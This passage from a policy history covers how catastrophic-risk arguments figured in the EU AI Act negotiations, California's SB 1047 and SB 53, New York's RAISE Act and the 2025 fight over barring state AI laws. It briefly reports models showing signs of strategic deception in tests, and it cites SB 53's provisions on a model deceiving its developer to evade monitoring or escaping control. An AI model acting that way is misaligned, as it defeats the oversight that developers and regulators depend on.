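| 19 November 2023 | Commission compromise | Documentation for all; extra monitoring for models with "systemic risk"; non-binding codes of practice |

ChatGPT made it urgent to decide how the Act should treat general models. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament settled on a separate Article 28b, which required developers to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, but did not list extinction.

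In October the negotiators moved towards two tiers of rules for foundation models, and Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all of them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes an early description of the upper tier, which covered models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood". The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier. Parliament wanted the criteria for it written into the Act, while the Council preferred to let the Commission set them within 18 months.

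### Four weeks in November and December

The agreement broke down at a technical meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ by a day). France and Germany, with Italy's support, no longer wanted any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's team walked out two hours early. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50%.

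On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wrote that the risks lay in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. They proposed that developers publish technical sheets about their models and follow a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes one Parliament official who called it "a declaration of war".

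The Commission produced its compromise the next day. It kept two tiers and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Even people who had seen the compromise were unsure how much it required of the upper tier. Kohn and van Neerven describe additional monitoring duties, while TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that the most powerful models would face only an extra, non-binding code.

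Parliament replied on 24 November that it could accept codes of practice as a supplement to binding transparency rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Three days later another technical meeting failed. Spain would offer only codes, while Parliament insisted on binding duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation, testing and cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

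The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for AI models in the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach to them "seems to have prevailed". Developers of models with systemic risk would have to evaluate the models, test them against attack, protect them from theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The rest of the talks, which lasted until late on 8 December, dealt largely with police and security powers.

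Nobody has published an account of why the three governments changed their position. They may have accepted the model rules in exchange for concessions from Parliament on policing. IAPP reported during the break in the talks that the Council was pressing Parliament to accept a package on surveillance close to the governments' own position, and that France was leading a demand for a broad military exemption. The sequence is consistent with such a trade but doesn't prove it.

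### What safety groups and scientists argued

The Future of Life Institute's public case in November was much more ordinary than its pause letter. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* mainly objected that the three governments would shift the burden onto companies that build applications, which can't repair a flaw in somebody else's model. The institute cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had made the same point on behalf of 45,000 firms. It also argued that voluntary codes don't work, since the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation.

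That text mentions catastrophe only briefly. The institute noted that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens, but it did not mention extinction.

*Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, follows a similar pattern. It acknowledges "perhaps even loss of control" in its first paragraph, then argues mostly from fairness to smaller firms and Europe's place in the market. It also uses the news that OpenAI had just dismissed and rehired its chief executive, which made it harder to argue that such companies should regulate themselves.

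Daniel Privitera, head of the German Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), told Visser (*AI Act*, 2023) that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. He also said that Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules.

Scientists outside the safety movement relied more on arguments about rights. On 26 November, Luciano Floridi and colleagues wrote to Macron, Meloni and Scholz in the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They warned of privacy violations, bias, threats to national security and the loss of Europe's lead in regulation. Two days later, as Bareis recounts in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure". The Mozilla Foundation argued for the interests of small firms, and Amnesty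 International for human rights.

The burden on downstream firms was a sensible choice of argument, because the three governments said they were protecting European business and this was a reason European business might prefer the rules. The Future of Life Institute was reframing the rule for an audience with an economic objection. Calling this strategic silence would go too far, because the institute had put its name to far more alarming claims that spring, and any official could look them up.

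What the groups said in private is mostly unknown. The closest thing to a record is KIRA's entry in the Bundestag lobby register, *AI Act* (2024). KIRA stated that it had pressed for binding transparency and evaluation duties, and for making providers, not just users, responsible for meeting them. The entry lists the clauses KIRA wanted but not the reasons it gave for them. The internal documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom of information requests mostly record what companies wanted. Someone may well have raised extinction with a minister in a conversation that went unrecorded.

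### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the meeting counts

Two start-ups had better access to the governments that mattered. Mistral, in Paris, was only months old and had about 20 employees, but Cédric O handled its lobbying. He had been Macron's digital minister until 2022 and owned part of the company. In October 2023 O warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral, though as a minister he had said in New York that Europe needed more regulation even if its rules then differed from America's.

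The German firm Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with the chancellor, ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications but not models, and this became the German position.

Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked O for lobbying on his old portfolio during an argument on X in late November. Tegmark was the person most closely associated with the pause letter, yet in that exchange he was talking about conflicts of interest.

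Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published the best-known figures on access to the Commission. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations (a share it gave as 86%), 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The following March, the group put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%, without giving the underlying numbers.

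The most likely explanation for the difference is that the first count came out in November, before the year was over. If senior officials held another 30 meetings and half were with industry, the share would fall to 78% (99 of 127). A change in how the group classified lobbyists could have had the same effect. One of its press releases that month added to the confusion by saying that 78% of senior officials had met industry, rather than that 78% of meetings were with industry (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024).

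Both figures show that industry had far more access than anyone else, but not that any meeting changed the text. They also cover the wrong institution for this dispute, since the Commission had proposed the two tiers and was trying to save them, while the French and German governments opposed them.

There is little sign that warnings of extinction provoked that resistance. Industry had made its main argument before the warnings began. According to TIME, Google told commissioners in the summer of 2022 that general-purpose systems were "not themselves high-risk". In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Renault and Siemens, attacked Parliament's draft in an open letter. The passages that Fortune (2023) quotes are about investment and a "critical productivity gap" with America.

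The governments made similar statements. At the Bletchley summit in early November, France, Germany and Italy signed the declaration that acknowledged possible catastrophic harm. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, could accept that warning, at least on paper, and still oppose the rule. He said at the same summit that "before regulating, we must innovate" and held up Mistral as a promising company.

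Lobbying records give little support to a subtler version of the charge, that alarm made Parliament more ambitious and so gave the companies something to lobby against. Members of Parliament registered 67 AI lobbying meetings in March 2023, more than in any other month that year. But the pause letter appeared only on 22 March, and the proposal to make chatbots high-risk is enough to explain the high number.

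### Catastrophic risk under other names

The negotiators settled on the word "systemic". EU law already required the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks, so the term was familiar, and nobody had to defend a view about whether AI could end the world to use it. In the AI Act, a systemic risk is roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread through the products built on them.

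Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if evaluations show it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides its capabilities are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of a word) of training text. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Biden's executive order had set a threshold ten times higher.

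Recital 110 is the closest the Act comes to the fears of 2023. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation but imposes no duty. This one refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The phrase about control comes word for word from the Bletchley declaration, and much of the rest comes from a code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days before the summit.

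This gives the extinction statement an indirect route into EU law, through Sunak and his summit. No such route existed five years earlier, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence in the Commission's expert group. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the other members did not take him seriously.

Still, the evidence that the catastrophic-risk argument saved the model rules is weak. Negotiators were already discussing an upper tier with risk assessments and outside audits in October, before Bletchley. The threshold also suited the governments that had wanted no rules. At the time it covered only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), while Mistral's new Mixtral model fell below it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis was also content.

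France and Germany gave up little by accepting a rule that applied only to American companies. Industrial interest explains the dispute and probably also which companies faced the strict rules. Fear of catastrophe explains more of what those companies have to do. Both motives favored limiting strict rules to the strongest models. Privitera wanted this, and Microsoft had told governments much the same in October, in a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

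Campaigners who cared mainly about rights did worse. The final text omitted most of the duties Parliament had wanted for ordinary models, such as checks on fundamental rights. Most of the scientists' letters had stressed the harms these duties addressed, so the public arguments that November are a poor guide to which clauses survived.

### The code of practice and the delays

The Act left the details of the systemic-risk duties to a code of practice, which outside experts drafted in 2024 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Privitera was one of his vice-chairs. The drafters thus included people who had argued in November 2023 about small firms and American rule-writing, or had only voiced concern.

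The March 2025 draft of the code required companies to assess a short list of severe risks, including loss of control, but left the assessment of others, such as risks to fundamental rights, largely optional. Benifei and other lawmakers who had worked on the Act protested in a letter. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was helping to draft the code, acknowledged to Fortune (2025) that the letter used strong wording about the law's scope. The final code, published that July, kept a compulsory list of four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

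Critics of the 2023 warnings had feared that a focus on extreme risks would draw attention away from present harms, and this supports that fear better than anything in the Senate hearings. But it happened in an expert drafting group more than a year after the vote, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer a short list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* blames industry lobbying rather than talk of extinction.

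Opponents next tried to postpone the Act. In 2025 the founders of Mistral and other European firms asked for a two-year pause that would have included the model duties, BeBeez reported. Those duties still took effect in August 2025. In November the Commission proposed delaying a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure. Talks on the delay collapsed in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. In May the negotiators reached a provisional deal to move the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, VOV World reported.

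So the Act's oldest rules, which the Commission proposed in 2021 for particular uses of AI, were delayed by 16 months. The model rules, which were added late and bitterly disputed, started on time, but their wording has left gaps. Researchers worry that models that design proteins, such as ESM3, could help someone make a biological weapon. Yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the Act's systemic-risk duties probably can't cover ESM3, because of how the law and the Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model.

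## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the law signed in 2025

California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier AI in August 2024 and another in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Because the two bills had the same author and went to the same governor, they come closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the Brussels negotiations, though much besides the text changed in the year between them.

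### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

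Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have sued, and for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for later ones.

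The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

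The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, and harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. Neither this definition nor the bill's findings mention extinction, though the clause on unsupervised models essentially describes loss of control in the language of criminal law.

### The argument over hypothetical risks

Supporters could hardly avoid discussing catastrophe, because the bill's purpose was to prevent one. They didn't have to mention extinction, and Wiener tried not to, but his critics brought it up anyway.

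On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to him about the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

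Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with "science fiction" fears out of *Terminator*. He wrote that, whatever the merits of that debate, such risks were "not the focus of this legislation". He discussed new pathogens and attacks on the power grid and banks, which he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)" harms. He also listed nine other bills, on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination, to show that the legislature had not forgotten present harms.

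Wiener was reframing the bill as a national security measure. He was also practising strategic silence if he privately believed the extinction argument, but his letter doesn't show whether he did. Despite the reframing, other members of Congress soon wrote to criticise the bill for dwelling on the most extreme harms imaginable, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported.

Part of the difficulty was that Wiener could choose his own words but could not undo what the bill's other supporters had already said. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all signed that statement, joined the law professor Lawrence Lessig in writing to Newsom in support of the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio,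 Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned of "severe risks" and called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Other objections concerned open models rather than extinction. Anyone can download and modify these models, and many start-ups build on them. Lofgren argued that companies would stop releasing them if the law held the original developer responsible for other people's misuse, and that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the bill's text confirms this. But the duty of reasonable care also covered lightly modified copies of a model, so the worry about liability was partly justified.

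The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), predicted that the bill would damage innovation, investment and America's technological lead. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Companies with this much at stake would probably have fought the bill even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

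Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, came closest to combining the two kinds of objection. He told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Three European governments had said much the same about the AI Act the previous November.

### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Bustamante recounts that in August Wiener removed a proposed new regulatory division and the penalty for perjury, partly on industry's advice. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Senate opposition had grown even though the bill had become milder. This fits Hojnacki and colleagues' finding that defenders of existing policy work harder once an issue becomes prominent. Still, the bill passed comfortably after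 legislators had heard months of talk about doomers.

Newsom had a month to decide. Bloomberg (2024) reported that he told a technology conference on 17 September, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," and said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. This is the best evidence from the time that the catastrophic-risk argument hurt the bill, because the governor was still undecided and was sorting risks the way the bill's opponents wanted. But the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that at the same event he spoke of a duty to address "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have".

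In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI was heading.

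Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Wiener complained that the governor's message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, since a governor who feared small models could have asked for a broader bill. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a simpler explanation. He said people in Sacramento faced a technical question and many warnings of harm from industry, and may have decided that a veto was the safer choice.

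Newsom also pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. Those bills set different rules from the vetoed one, so his signing them doesn't prove that present harms are the better argument. A law on deepfakes doesn't require anyone to test a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and a law that did would still concern harms that had not yet happened, however its supporters described them. If Newsom's real objection was that the evidence was thin, softer language would not have answered it.

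### The experts' report on the time left to act

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill, but they wrote that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely."

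Their main example was the internet. Its designers built the early network for a small community whose members trusted each other, and academics were already pressing for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him, but nobody repaired the underlying design. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged some differences with AI, such as developers' ability to test a model in isolation first. They didn't estimate when the window for AI would close.

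They also wrote that they were uncertain whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but that if those people were, inaction would have extremely serious consequences. A governor could accept this conditional argument without judging how likely disaster was.

The report also updated the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Recent models had also shown signs of strategic deception in tests. The group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and warned that companies' disclosures would not be enough without independent checks.

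### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. That vote came before the final report, so it doesn't measure support for the law that Newsom signed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, describes a bill that "takes a very light-touch approach". It lists many late concessions to opponents, including dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

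The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
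| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developer describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

For the smallest company subject to the main duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

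The remaining duties have some force. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report serious dangers without retaliation. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

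SB 53 also narrowed the reporting duty. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft or escape of a model if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft only if somebody is hurt. The same applies to a loss of control, unless the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk.

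While the duties shrank, the language of catastrophe became, if anything, more explicit. SB 53 replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of three things:

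- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law's findings also list "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk. Legislators who read the Assembly committee's analysis saw a more alarming version of the argument. The analysis quoted the 2023 extinction statement and compared badly aligned AI to the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*.

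Anthropic now fully supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it favored disclosure requirements over "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said that it and other leading companies already did most of what the bill required. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They had earlier relied on calling the risks hypothetical, but now argued that by exempting smaller companies, the bill neglected "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

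FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records 59 Assembly votes in favour of the 2025 bill, eleven more than SB 1047 had received. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the final vote as 29 to 8 and attributes it to the Assembly, but the total fits the 40-member Senate. If this was the Senate vote, the chamber split almost exactly as it had over the much stricter bill of 2024.

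### What else changed between the two bills

Newsom signed a law that kept the words and lost many of the obligations, so the pair does not show that the words had been the obstacle. It doesn't prove that the obligations were the obstacle either, because several other things had changed:

- Developers' own tests had produced more evidence of dangerous abilities, especially in biology.
- The warning now came from experts whom the governor had chosen, as well as from campaigners.
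- The federal background was different. In the veto message Newsom had pointed to guidance on the way from a federal AI safety institute. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order and Congress had debated barring state AI laws.
- The major developers had made it standard practice to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them asked for less that was new.
- Newsom had promised in 2024 to work on legislation, which would have made a second veto awkward.
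- The Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm among the bill's sponsors.

The change of sponsor gives some support to the view that talk of extinction was a political liability, since the group most closely associated with the word was no longer a sponsor. But the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory were both registered supporters of SB 53, so critics could still call it a doomers' bill.

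One of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, looks weaker in hindsight. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and put its main duties only on companies with large revenues, although the working group had specifically cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Newsom may have accepted the narrow scope because the duties were now light, or because he had changed his mind about the danger. In either case, the scope of SB 1047 was probably not what decided the veto.

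SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 to pass. The veto led directly to the working group, and Anthropic could present the new bill as the reasonable alternative to the old one. Even so, the veto set SB 1047's sponsors back a year, and they lost the ban on releasing dangerous models.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. The June version went further than SB 53 by barring companies from releasing unsafe models and allowing penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's announcement of the law, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, repeated the California experts' warning that the opportunity to act "may not remain open indefinitely".

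A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its text with that of California's law, SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that her opening proposal was nearly word for word the same as SB 53.

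The negotiations removed the ban on unsafe releases and a test that would have covered companies based on their computing spending rather than their revenue. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and companies no longer had to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, IAPP noted. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, including those a company reasonably believes have happened. They also got a new state office to oversee AI and a requirement that companies describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" risks.

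Hochul would not accept the ban on release, but she evidently had no great difficulty with the language of catastrophic risk and loss of control, since the text she proposed in exchange was full of it. New York is only a partial check, though, because it is not independent of California. Her proposal copied California's law, and both governors faced many of the same companies.

Settling for a weak law first also has a drawback. Bores said some in the industry had been treating SB 53 as "the ceiling on AI safety". Once one state has passed a compromise, opponents elsewhere can offer it as the reasonable choice, and sponsors must fight for each provision that goes further. But companies that already have to comply in California have less reason to resist similar rules in New York.

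Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The state Senate passed the promised amendments by 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

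SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and several federal bills introduced that year borrow its definitions. The state's Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents companies have reported.

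## The 2025 fight over barring state AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were both still bills when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. A federal rule that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject is said to preempt them. Congress usually preempts state laws by replacing them with a federal standard, but the moratorium contained no standard. The Senate removed it from the federal budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium's opponents included people who feared an AI catastrophe, but very few opponents had talked about one.

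### A moratorium in a budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 13 May, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Supporters argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American firms and help China.

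The full House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May, after adding an exemption to the moratorium for state laws that impose criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

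Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because opponents can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely. Republicans had 53 seats. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that has no real bearing on the budget, and it takes 60 votes to overcome the objection. The sponsors therefore had to present a ban on state AI laws as a spending measure.

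The House text tied the moratorium to $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that nobody could seriously call a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws a necessary condition of that spending. Senate Republicans then made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on Byrd rule objections, let this version stay in the bill, according to Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation*.

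### The deal that collapsed

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium. On Sunday 29 June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort to pass the moratorium. Under the compromise, it would last five years, and states could keep enforcing general laws on matters such as children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped the deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

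The exemption in the Congressional Record (2025) text protects such laws only if they apply to AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law written for AI mainly burdens AI. If a state required chatbots to check their users' ages, for example, a company could argue on that basis that the burden was disproportionate, and the state would have to defend the law in court.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, published an analysis of the wording that Sunday night. On Monday advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, according to Transformer. The right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office that day to try to change her mind. By that night she had abandoned the deal. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily", withdrew it, and proposed removing the whole moratorium by voice vote.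 Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was much weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Neil Chilson, a supporter of preemption, said that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party once they knew they had lost, and that the opponents had won a close fight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Chilson in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* and believes him. The Center for American Progress (2025), which had opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the vote as near-universal opposition to the idea. It blamed the defeat on how the sponsors had fitted the moratorium to the reconciliation rules.

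A count of likely votes also suggests a close fight. An amendment fails on a tie, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf names three Republican rebels: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Blackburn could well have been the fourth, though there may have been others.

### What the opponents said

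Blackburn gave her reasons on the Senate floor, saying that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or on AI imitations of performers while the states were protecting children and entertainers. She also mentioned the concerns of governors, attorneys general and state legislators.

Many state officials had written to Congress. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors said they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a Senate speech given on 3 June, mentions letters from 40 attorneys general and from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. The official record prints the speech under Jeff Merkley's name, but Ed Markey almost certainly gave it, since the speaker says he wrote the bill in the title. He talked about advertisements for weight-loss drugs aimed at teenage girls, algorithms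 that deny old people medical care, and biased hiring software.

The conservatives who campaigned hardest against the moratorium were angry at tech companies. Davis told Bannon's audience that it was an "AI amnesty" for monopolists, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

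On 30 June the Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published 13 statements against the compromise in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The table shows some of them.

| Organisation | Objection |
|---|---|
| Coalition of more than 130 groups | States would have to prove that child-safety laws do not overburden AI |
| Common Sense Media | States would lose recent progress in protecting children |
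| International Longshore & Warehouse Union | States could not protect workers from automation |
| Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | States could not regulate self-driving cars |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The moratorium would still cover many children's safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act |

None of the 13 extracts mentions mass casualties, loss of control or extinction. But the committee's staff chose them, and had good reason to pick arguments that might persuade a Republican senator.

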